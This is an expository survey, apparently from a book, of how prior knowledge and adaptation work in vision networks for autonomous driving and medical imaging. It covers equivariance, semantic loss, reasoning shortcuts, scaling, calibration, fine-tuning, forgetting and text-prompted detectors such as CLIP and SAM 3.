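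### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some recent driving systems use vision-language models, which take in camera images and produce text, so the system can write that it is slowing for a cyclist before it plans its path. A passenger or an investigator can read this text without training, but it may have nothing to do with why the car brakes.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes, then corrupted or removed the images. The models often still gave plausible answers. These answers came from general knowledge of traffic and hints in the question, so a sensible description of a scene was poor evidence that the model had used the image.

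In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether driving models' written reasoning affects the path they plan. They trained models with and without different parts of the input. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned path, but removing the car's recent motion and navigation instructions made it much worse. The reasoning in these models was mostly a by-product, so an investigator who relied on it after a crash could easily misidentify the cause.

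Developers can train a model so that its stated reasons match its actions more closely. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding such matches during reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37%. This makes contradictions such as a car announcing a stop and then driving on rarer. But a model can learn to produce matching words and actions from the same inputs without either depending on the other. Engineers can check for this by editing the stated reason, for instance by deleting a cyclist from the text but not from the images, and seeing whether the planned path changes.

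## Experiments on building knowledge into a network

Engineers can give a deep network prior knowledge, such as the fact that a traffic light is never red and green at once, although critics say this isn't easy. Engineers have at least five places to put this knowledge, which differ mainly in what they guarantee.

| Where the knowledge enters | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add shifted and resized copies of each image | None |
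| Architecture | Apply the same weights everywhere in the image | Holds for every input, as far as the design is exact |
| Loss | Penalise a light that is both red and green | None |
| Output correction | Delete one of two contradictory labels | Every output obeys the rule |
| Maps and other sensors | Look up where the stop signs are | Only as good as the map or sensor |

### Symmetry in the data and the architecture

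Engineers can teach a network that a pedestrian who appears ten pixels further left is still a pedestrian by training it on altered copies of each image, a method called data augmentation. *SEIS* (2026) scored how well networks preserved geometric information when an image was shifted, turned or stretched. Networks trained with augmentation scored about 0.62, compared with 0.45 without it. Augmentation is less dependable for some changes. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) resized single objects against a fixed background and found that training on such images helped but did not reliably make a network's output follow the change.

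The alternative is to design the network so that it has to respect the symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, give the usual definition. A network $f$ is equivariant to a set of changes if, for every change $g$ in the set and every input $x$,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

In an equivariant network, changing the input and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then changing the output. If a pedestrian moves ten pixels left, the detected box should too. The label "pedestrian" should stay the same. This special case, $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$, is called invariance.

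Convolution follows from this equation. Take a single row of $n$ pixels and a layer that computes weighted sums, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$, with $n^2$ separate weights. If shifting the row by one pixel must shift the output by one, then $W_{i+1,\,j+1}$ has to equal $W_{ij}$. Each weight therefore depends only on the distance between the two positions:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\, x_j$$

This is a convolution, and for 1,000 pixels it cuts the number of weights from a million to 1,000. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a proof of the general result that convolutions are the only equivariant weighted sums for a large family of symmetries, including rotations.

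Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) notes that it holds for shifts in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other, which doesn't happen in camera images. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that another cause is aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a layer samples a pattern too coarsely. Operations such as the ReLU contributed to aliasing even in networks designed to be equivariant.

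Engineers also have to choose the right symmetry. A network that is invariant to mirror images must give the same answer for a left-turn arrow and a right-turn arrow. Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. Invariance to rotation makes more sense for cells under a microscope, which have no natural "up".

Where a symmetry holds, building it into the network may work better than augmentation. *REViT* (2026) reports 79.27% accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer that is equivariant to rotations and reflections, compared with 72.08% for a plain transformer trained on rotated and flipped images. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the symmetry, because REViT also contains convolutions, which the plain transformer lacks. Learning to recognise upside-down photographs may also have reduced the plain transformer's accuracy on upright ones.

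### Rules in the loss

Many useful facts are rules about labels and have nothing to do with symmetry. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned such rules into a term that engineers can add to the ordinary loss. They treat each output $p_i$ as the probability that statement $i$ is true, and they work out the probability that a random draw from these outputs would obey the rule $\alpha$. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant factor:

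$$L(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum covers every combination $x$ of true and false statements that obeys the rule.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one lamp of a traffic light is lit, and the network gives 0.7 for red, 0.4 for amber and 0.1 for green. Three combinations obey the rule:

| Lamp lit | Calculation | Probability |
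|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.378 |
| Amber only | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.108 |
| Green only | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.018 |

They add up to 0.504, so the loss is $-\ln 0.504 \approx 0.685$. If training moves the outputs to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.148. It would fall just as far if the 0.95 were for green. Because the rule lowers the loss for any definite answer, the network can learn which answer is right only from labelled images.

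Computing the semantic loss requires no labels, so engineers can apply it to unlabelled images. In Xu and colleagues' tests of image classification, it helped most when few images had labels. With only 100 labelled handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With all the labels, it raised accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.36%. Most of the gain with few labels probably came from pushing the network towards confident answers, since an older method that does this without any logic reached 96.27%.

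More complicated rules can help even when every example has a label. Xu and colleagues used 1,600 examples to train a network to find the shortest path across a small grid. Adding the rule that an answer must be a connected path between the right two points raised the share of answers that obeyed it from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. But 30% of the answers still broke the rule, which would be far too many if the rule mattered for safety.

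Engineers can also design the loss to penalize worse mistakes more heavily. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, asked 50 people how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of classes in a set of ten, such as cars and trucks. Weighting the loss by their answers lowered accuracy only from 91.85% to 91.17%. However, how reasonable a mistake seems is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since mistaking a distant pedestrian for a post is understandable but could kill someone.

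### Rules for the road

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first public driving dataset with requirements written as logical rules. It has 243 rules for 22 videos in which people had marked road users and traffic lights with 41 labels. Most of the rules (214) forbid two labels from applying together, such as red light and green light. Others are conditional, such as the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules allow only about five million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

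Six detectors trained on the videos without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Many of these violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A box with no labels breaks two rules, one requiring a road user or traffic light in every box and one requiring a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, and the share of faulty predictions rose to 99% when the detectors reported only labels they were very confident about. But all six detectors sometimes labelled a light as both red and green.

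Giunchiglia and colleagues first added the rules to the loss. In one version, the penalty for breaking the rule "not both red and green" is $1 - \min(1, (1-r)+(1-g))$, where $r$ and $g$ are the outputs for red and green. If $r = 0.7$ and $g = 0.6$, the penalty is $1 - (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3$. Accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of predictions that broke a rule did not fall significantly.

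Giunchiglia and colleagues then corrected the outputs after detection, so that every final prediction obeyed all 243 rules. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate. If a detector reports both red and green, deleting either label counts as one change, regardless of which is more likely to be wrong. When changes to the labels that a detector usually gets right were penalised more heavily, accuracy never fell. The best system, which combined this correction with a rule-based loss, scored 31.81, against 30.78 for the same detector without rules. A score of 100 would mean finding and labelling everything correctly without false alarms.

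The rules therefore made the detector's outputs completely consistent and raised accuracy by about one point. Consistency is valuable to a planner that would otherwise receive "red and green" for the same light, but a detector can satisfy every rule and still label a red light as green. Giunchiglia and colleagues considered the effort of writing 243 rules negligible compared with labelling the videos. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) found that rules again improved performance on a larger American dataset, although training took about 2.75 times as long.

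Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a more ambitious correction. They argue that a cyclist is defined as a person propelling a wheeled vehicle, regardless of appearance, so no amount of training on images can produce a perfect cyclist detector. In their design, a fast network classifies the object first, and a slower reasoning program runs if the result is uncertain and there is time. The program might use other networks to check whether the object has wheels or a rider.

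When the car has no time to reason, Salay and Czarnecki would have it act safely for every likely class. If a calibrated network gives 0.55 for "cyclist", 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "car", the car should choose an action that is safe for both cyclists and pedestrians, which together cover 95% of the probability. This is sensible even if the reasoning part doesn't work. They did not test the design, and the reasoning would depend on networks returning correct results for its queries.

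### Right decisions from wrong concepts

A network can obey a correct rule and still learn the wrong meanings for the concepts in it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies these errors, known as reasoning shortcuts, in systems where a network recognises concepts and logical rules turn them into a decision. The training data usually contain the right decisions but not the right concepts.

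In their driving example, the car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network can make every decision correctly while classifying each pedestrian as a red light. If an engineer then reused the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians during emergencies.

The number of such shortcuts can be surprisingly large. Let $g$ be the real situation, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts the network reports and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a decision. Training on decisions alone accepts any $\alpha$ that satisfies

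$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four situations. When neither is present, the car should go, and the network has to report neither. In each of the other three, the car should stop, and it will stop whether the network reports a red light, a pedestrian or both. The network can therefore drive perfectly in $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways, but only one of them identifies the concepts correctly in every situation.

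More data of the same kind would not help, because the data already include all four situations. Marconato and colleagues confirmed this by training models to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every pair of digits, yet 83% to 100% of well-trained models, depending on the method, had learned a shortcut.

Recognising each concept separately removes many shortcuts. If the output for red lights can depend only on the traffic light, and the output for pedestrians only on the people, just one of the 27 possibilities remains. A carmaker could get close to this by giving the first network only cropped images of traffic lights. In the digit task, separating the concepts cut the share of models with shortcuts to zero.

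Separation fails if the training data omit an important case. Suppose pedestrians appear in the data only when the light is also red. A network that never reports pedestrians would then still make every training decision correctly, even with separate concepts. Pedestrians who step out at a green light are rare, so a real dataset could plausibly omit them.

Marconato and colleagues also ran tests on BDD-OIA, a real driving dataset with 21 concepts and four actions. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of what is there and raises few false alarms. A system guaranteed to obey the rules scored 71.4 out of 100 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. When it was also trained on labelled concepts, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2.

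Part of the problem is the dataset. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2020 paper that introduced BDD-OIA, lists a traffic light as a reason to stop 5,381 times and a person 163 times. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) notes that the labels include pedestrians only if they caused the car to stop. The labels therefore omit people crossing in front of a car already waiting at a red light. A network trained on these labels learns to overlook some pedestrians, and a low concept score may partly reflect such labels.

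Later work has explained the problem better than it has solved it. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every decision unchanged, a model can't learn from the decisions which concept is which. The ambulance rule breaks the symmetry between red lights and pedestrians, so training on ordinary cars and ambulances together would remove that shortcut. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides artificial street scenes, including the ambulance case, in which researchers can check every concept. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) aims only to make a model less sure of the concepts that a shortcut may affect.

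Obeying the rules is poor evidence that a network has identified the concepts in a scene correctly. Someone still has to label a sample of those concepts and check the network's output against the labels.

### Whether scale replaces built-in structure

If Sutton is right, hand-built structure should matter less as data and computation grow. Vision transformers are a good test of this because they have much less knowledge of images built in than convolutional networks. A typical one cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches. The network can combine information from any two patches, however far apart, and has to learn from the training images which patches are neighbours.

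Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained convolutional networks and transformers on parts of a Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs. A convolutional network did much better than a transformer that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but the transformer did better with 90 million or more. Their largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network that took about four times as much computation to train. The transformers also learned the layout of an image, since they represented the positions of nearby patches in similar ways.

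Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions built into a design. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was overstated. A convolutional network trained on about four billion photographs, with as much computation as the large transformers had received, reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 90.2% to 90.45% for comparable transformers. Convolution reduced the amount of data needed when data were scarce, without lowering accuracy when they were plentiful. Smith and colleagues nevertheless see their result as support for Sutton, because data and computation mattered far more than the choice between the two designs.

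Results differ for problems with exact physical symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues trained transformers to predict how simulated solid objects move and collide. They compared a transformer that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions with an ordinary one that had to learn those symmetries. With little data, the equivariant network did much better, but data augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times. With unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of computation they tested. By their fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

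The two fitted curves converge slowly. If they held indefinitely, the ordinary transformer would catch up at about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, a hundred million times the largest number used in the study. That estimate is very uncertain because the difference between the slopes is within the margin of error. Comparing the networks by operations also favors the equivariant network, which uses current hardware less efficiently.

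Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an even stronger effect when predicting the forces between atoms, where the advantage of equivariant networks grew with scale. Adding the symmetry to the loss did not give the same benefit as building it into the architecture.

The results for photographs fit the defenders' prediction that the benefit of built-in knowledge fades with scale, while the results for physics fit the critics' prediction. A likely reason is that the symmetries of physics are exact and the physics task requires precise numbers, whereas a network can name the object in a photograph using only approximate geometry. Detecting pedestrians is more like the photograph task, while estimating their distance and speed is more like the physics task.

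*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that larger networks and better training could increase equivariance more than changing the architecture. But it found that every kind of network was less equivariant on new images than on its training images. Built-in knowledge should therefore help most where training examples are few. Hospitals, for example, rarely have millions of labelled scans of one disease, and a carmaker may have billions of images but will have very few of a person lying in the road.

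### When the knowledge is wrong

Some physical facts are safe to impose on every output. In the experiments with solid objects, Brehmer and colleagues forced both networks to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved predictions substantially in early tests. The same constraint would work for a truck but not for a pedestrian, whose arms and legs move separately.

Rules about behaviour are riskier. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because people don't always do so. The software in the 2018 Uber crash did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from crossings. Even the rule that a traffic light shows exactly one colour at a time is wrong in Britain, where red and amber show together just before green.

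Geometry can mislead too, if engineers combine it with a false assumption. On a flat road, a car can estimate the distance $Z$ and height $H$ of a person from the image:

$$Z = \frac{F\,h}{v}, \qquad H = \frac{Z\,s}{F}$$

Here $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $h$ is the camera's height above the road, $v$ is how far the person's feet appear below the horizon, and $s$ is the person's height in the image. With $F = 2{,}000$, $h = 1.5$ metres, $v = 150$ and $s = 170$, the person is 20 metres away and 1.7 metres tall.

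If the road ahead rises so that the person stands 0.75 metres higher than the road under the car, the feet appear only 75 pixels below the horizon. The same formulas then give a distance of 40 metres and a height of 3.4 metres. A filter that deletes impossibly tall pedestrians would delete this real person. A lidar could prevent this by measuring the distance directly.

Maps can be very useful when the camera's view is poor, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. The odds that a stop sign is present, given the image, are the odds before using the image multiplied by how much more likely the image is with a sign than without one. Suppose a branch covers most of a sign, so that the image is only twice as likely with a sign as without. If one junction in ten has a stop sign, the odds are 1 to 9 before using the image and 2 to 9 afterwards, a probability of 18%. If a map shows a sign there,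 and 99% of the signs it shows are real, the odds are 99 to 1 before using the image and 198 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 99.5%.

An old map can do as much harm. Suppose workers put up a new sign last week, and the camera's image is 30 times as likely if the sign is there as if it isn't. The next table gives the car's probability that the sign is real.

| Information about the junction | Odds before looking | Probability of a sign |
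|---|---|---|
| No map | 1 to 9 | 77% |
| Map shows no sign, assumed wrong once in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 2.9% |
| Map shows no sign, assumed wrong once in 50 | 1 to 49 | 38% |

If missing a sign is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability of a sign is above 4.8%. It would stop without a map, or with a map whose error rate allowed for recent changes, but it would drive through if engineers trusted the map too much. They can avoid this mistake by using the map to add stop signs that the camera missed, but never to cancel ones that it detected. The car will then sometimes stop for a sign that was recently removed, which is annoying and occasionally risky, but usually much less dangerous than missing a new one.

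## Experiments on giving a network a new task

A mapmaker can add a new stop sign to a car's map in minutes. Changing what a network does can be nearly as quick, or it can take months. In the Frostbite argument, every new goal was a reason to retrain, but clinics and carmakers face at least four kinds of change, and they can sometimes make two of them without changing the network's weights.

| Change | Example | What engineers alter |
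|---|---|---|
| New costs | A clinic decides that missing a tumour is worse than it had assumed | The decision threshold |
| New frequencies | A hospital starts using its network to screen healthy people | The outputs, with a formula |
| New place or sensor | A clinic buys a different make of scanner | Usually the weights |
| New class or rule | Electric scooters appear on the roads | The list of outputs, and usually the weights |

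### New costs and new frequencies

Suppose a network outputs a probability $p$ that a scan shows a tumour. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of missing a tumour (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Ignoring the scan has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Flagging is therefore better when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

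If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If the clinic later lowers this ratio to 49, the threshold rises to 0.02 and the network does not change.

This requires good calibration, and when the threshold is low, the calibration must hold at very small probabilities, where it is hard to check. If a network is calibrated, about ten of every 1,000 scans with outputs close to 0.01 should contain tumours, but chance alone could easily produce five or 15. The usual measure of calibration error hardly helps, because if the true rate were 0.02, it would record an error of only 0.01, although the clinic would be underestimating the risk by a factor of two.

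A change in how common a disease is also needs only arithmetic, at least in principle. Developers sometimes train on balanced data, with as many diseased patients as healthy ones. Suppose a network trained this way outputs 0.9 for a scan, and a hospital wants to use it for screening, where 1% of people have the disease. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

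Here $\pi$ is the share of people with the disease in the training data and $\pi'$ is the share at screening. The odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so the probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.083.

Counting people gives the same answer. On balanced data, an output of 0.9 means that scans with this output are nine times as common among diseased people as among healthy ones. If 9% of diseased people and 1% of healthy people have such a scan, then screening 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, will find it in 9 of the ill and 99 of the 9,900 who are well. Only 9 of these 108 people have the disease.

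By the same formula, an output of 0.5 becomes exactly 0.01 at screening. A hospital that still flags every scan above 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

This correction also needs calibrated outputs, which softmax alone doesn't provide, as Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*.

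The other requirement is that each class looks the same as before. Screening can break this requirement, because tumours in people without symptoms tend to be smaller and at an earlier stage. If two hospitals differed only in how common a disease was, a network with a fixed threshold would detect the same share of diseased patients at both, so a different share is a sign that the requirement isn't met. The X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues tested detected a far smaller share of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford than at the NIH, so the images, the patients' condition or the labels must have differed as well as the frequency of the disease.

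### Fine-tuning and what it can distort

A new place or sensor usually changes how the images look. The National Academies committee notes that networks trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. It also describes a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but lost easily to human champions after small changes to the track.

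The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues training from the weights of an existing network. To add scooter riders to a pedestrian detector, engineers might take these steps:

1. Collect and label images of scooter riders, and keep images of the old classes.
2. Replace the last layer, known as the head, with one that has an extra output and random starting weights.
3. Train all the weights on the labelled images, in small steps.
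4. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of images stops improving.
5. Test the result on the old classes as well as the new one.

Linear probing takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains only the head and leaves the other layers frozen. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten tests of distribution shift. In one, networks learned to classify satellite images of North America and were then tested on images of Africa and Europe.

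| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better on images like those in the new training set but clearly worse on shifted data. An engineer who tested only on the familiar images would have chosen fine-tuning and missed this weakness.

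A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the pretrained layers compute one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the head multiplies it by $v$. Let $x_1$ be evidence that a camera picks up by day and $x_2$ evidence that it picks up at night. The correct score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but all the new training images were taken by day, so $x_2$ is always 0 in them.

Linear probing changes only $v$ and settles on $v = 2$, which is correct by day and at night. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, and with very small steps it stops at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. Their product is 2, so the daytime scores are perfect. But the training images do not affect $b_2$, so a night-time score that should be 2 comes out as 1.25. Starting fine-tuning from the head that linear probing found avoids this problem, because $v$ is already correct and no parameter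 needs to change.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer networks without ReLUs. In real networks, they confirmed that fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones, and that the two-step method changed both far less. Stopping the training earlier didn't solve the problem, since fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing even when they used the shifted data to choose the stopping point.

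However, fine-tuning did better on the two tests where the shifted data closely resembled the familiar data, and when the pretrained features were poor. A hospital adapting a network trained on web photographs may have this second problem, because features that suit photographs don't necessarily suit scans. The two-step method is a sensible default, since it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten shifted datasets with about the same amount of computation.

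### Forgetting and lost plasticity

Fine-tuning a network only on a new task can also destroy its performance on an old one, because the training changes weights that the old task depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss $L_{\text{new}}$ for moving weights that mattered to the old task, so training minimises

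$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old task's loss would rise if that weight changed. If changing either of two weights would help the new task equally, but $F$ is nine times as large for the first, training moves the first weight only a ninth as far as the second.

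Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. Ordinary training on the second task sharply reduced performance on the first. A penalty that protected all weights equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. Elastic weight consolidation let the network learn the second task while still performing well on the first.

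They also trained DQN-style agents on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 out of 10 without the penalty, but with it the agents learned several games. The agents also had a few weights reserved for each game and a memory of recent play, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but found that it slightly slows learning of the new task.

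A carmaker that has kept its old images can often prevent forgetting more simply, by mixing them into the new training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accept that forgetting does not occur when training mixes examples from all the tasks, but object that storing and replaying everything becomes impractical as tasks multiply. The penalty is more useful to a hospital that can't mix in old examples because it had to delete its patients' scans or bought a network without the training data.

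Repeated retraining can cause a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) found in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that this loss can be severe over a sequence of thousands of tasks made from ImageNet. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a selection of the network's units during training. Researchers are still studying the cause. The works cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) include separate explanations based on curvature and on a "spectral collapse".

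Loss of plasticity is probably a minor problem for cars and scanners today. A company that updates its network every month would take more than 80 years to reach 1,000 updates, and it can start each update from the same pretrained weights instead of from last month's network. The problem would matter much more for a system that kept learning while in use.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

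A retrained network that passes all the old accuracy tests may still behave differently from the one it replaces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. Rudin saw hope in such a set of models because one of them might be easy to understand, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that developers get an arbitrary member of the set.

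In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

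Larger networks with broader training had the same problem to a lesser degree. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a network that had trained on 300 million images. Pairs of copies disagreed on 6.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on 25.3% of photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The figures for ResNet-50 were 16.0% and 50.9%.

They also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth type. The copies' scores varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. This undermines the simple corrections for frequencies and the severity of errors, because a threshold that suits one copy on a new camera may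 be wrong for another copy that matched it in every earlier test.

The evidence from the eye clinic is modest because it comes from only ten copies and 287 images from the new camera. The ImageNet results are much stronger, though pixelation that severe is rare on a working camera. Together, these results are a good reason to repeat tests on unusual conditions after every retraining, even if the data and the design haven't changed. A partial remedy may be to train several copies and keep the one that does best on those tests.

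### Classes defined in words

These experiments mostly used networks with a fixed list of classes. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which offered a way to add a class without training. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training on images and their captions makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. To build a classifier, an engineer writes one phrase per class. The computer measures the similarity between the image and each phrase, multiplies it by a learned factor and applies softmax. Suppose the factor is 100 and an engineer classifies an image first with two phrases, then with three:

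| Phrase | Similarity | Probability with two phrases | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a pedestrian" | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| "a cyclist" | 0.22 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| "a person riding a scooter" | 0.27 | not used | 0.876 |

Adding the phrase lowered the probability of "a pedestrian" from 0.953 to 0.118, even though it changed no weights and so caused no forgetting in the usual sense. If the image shows someone walking past a parked scooter, adding the new class has caused an error in an old one.

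Later models use phrases to find objects as well as classify images. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. A user can also draw a box around one example. The model estimates the probability that the named object appears anywhere in the image, and the probability that each candidate matches if the object is present. It multiplies the two to score each candidate, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72.

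A model that accepts any phrase must also learn to recognize when nothing in the image matches it. Carion and colleagues trained such a model on phrases for plausible things that were missing from the image. Training with 30 of these phrases per image raised the model's score for judging whether something was present from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

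Defining a class in words also brings back the problem of saying what a pedestrian is. If a carmaker types "pedestrian", the labels on Meta's training images determine whether someone in a wheelchair counts. Carion and colleagues used three expert annotators for each phrase in their main test because even simple phrases have several valid readings. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that skill in prompting SAM2 with clicks and boxes doesn't carry over directly to SAM3, since results now depend on how well words and images match.

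On its own, SAM 3 handles only simple phrases with one or two attributes, though a language model can break a longer request into several such phrases. Following a new rule may require more than recognizing a new kind of object. For example, when a car should stop for a school bus depends on the bus's lights and stop arm and on the layout of the road. Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble with this.

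The largest network in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 7 billion weights and learned from images without labels. Engineers freeze it and train only a small head for each task. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used a head with about 2.1 million weights for X-rays, or 0.03% as many as the frozen network. With its frozen network, DINOv3 scored 66.1 out of 100 for finding objects in the COCO collection of everyday photographs, better than specialised systems that had fine-tuned all their weights.

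### Specialist images, rare classes and shifted data

SAM 3 scored 54.1 on its developers' main test of finding the objects a phrase names, compared with 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier system. The test excludes detections with a confidence below 0.5, so it doesn't measure how the model would perform in a car that brakes whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 0.048.

Performance varied greatly with the type of image. The next table gives detection scores out of 100 on two groups of datasets, before any new training and after each model had ten examples per class.

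| Images | Model | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied everyday subjects (ODinW13) | SAM 3 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Specialist subjects (RF100-VL) | SAM 3 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| Specialist subjects (RF100-VL) | Grounding DINO, an older detector | 15.7 | 33.7 |
| Specialist subjects (RF100-VL) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model | 11.6 | 9.8 |

Without examples, SAM 3 did no better on specialist images than the older detector. Ten examples more than doubled its score, which is impressive for so little data, but the resulting 36.5 is still far too low to rely on. Gemini got its examples in the prompt instead of through training, and they didn't help. Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 struggles with medical terms, aircraft types and thermal images without extra training.

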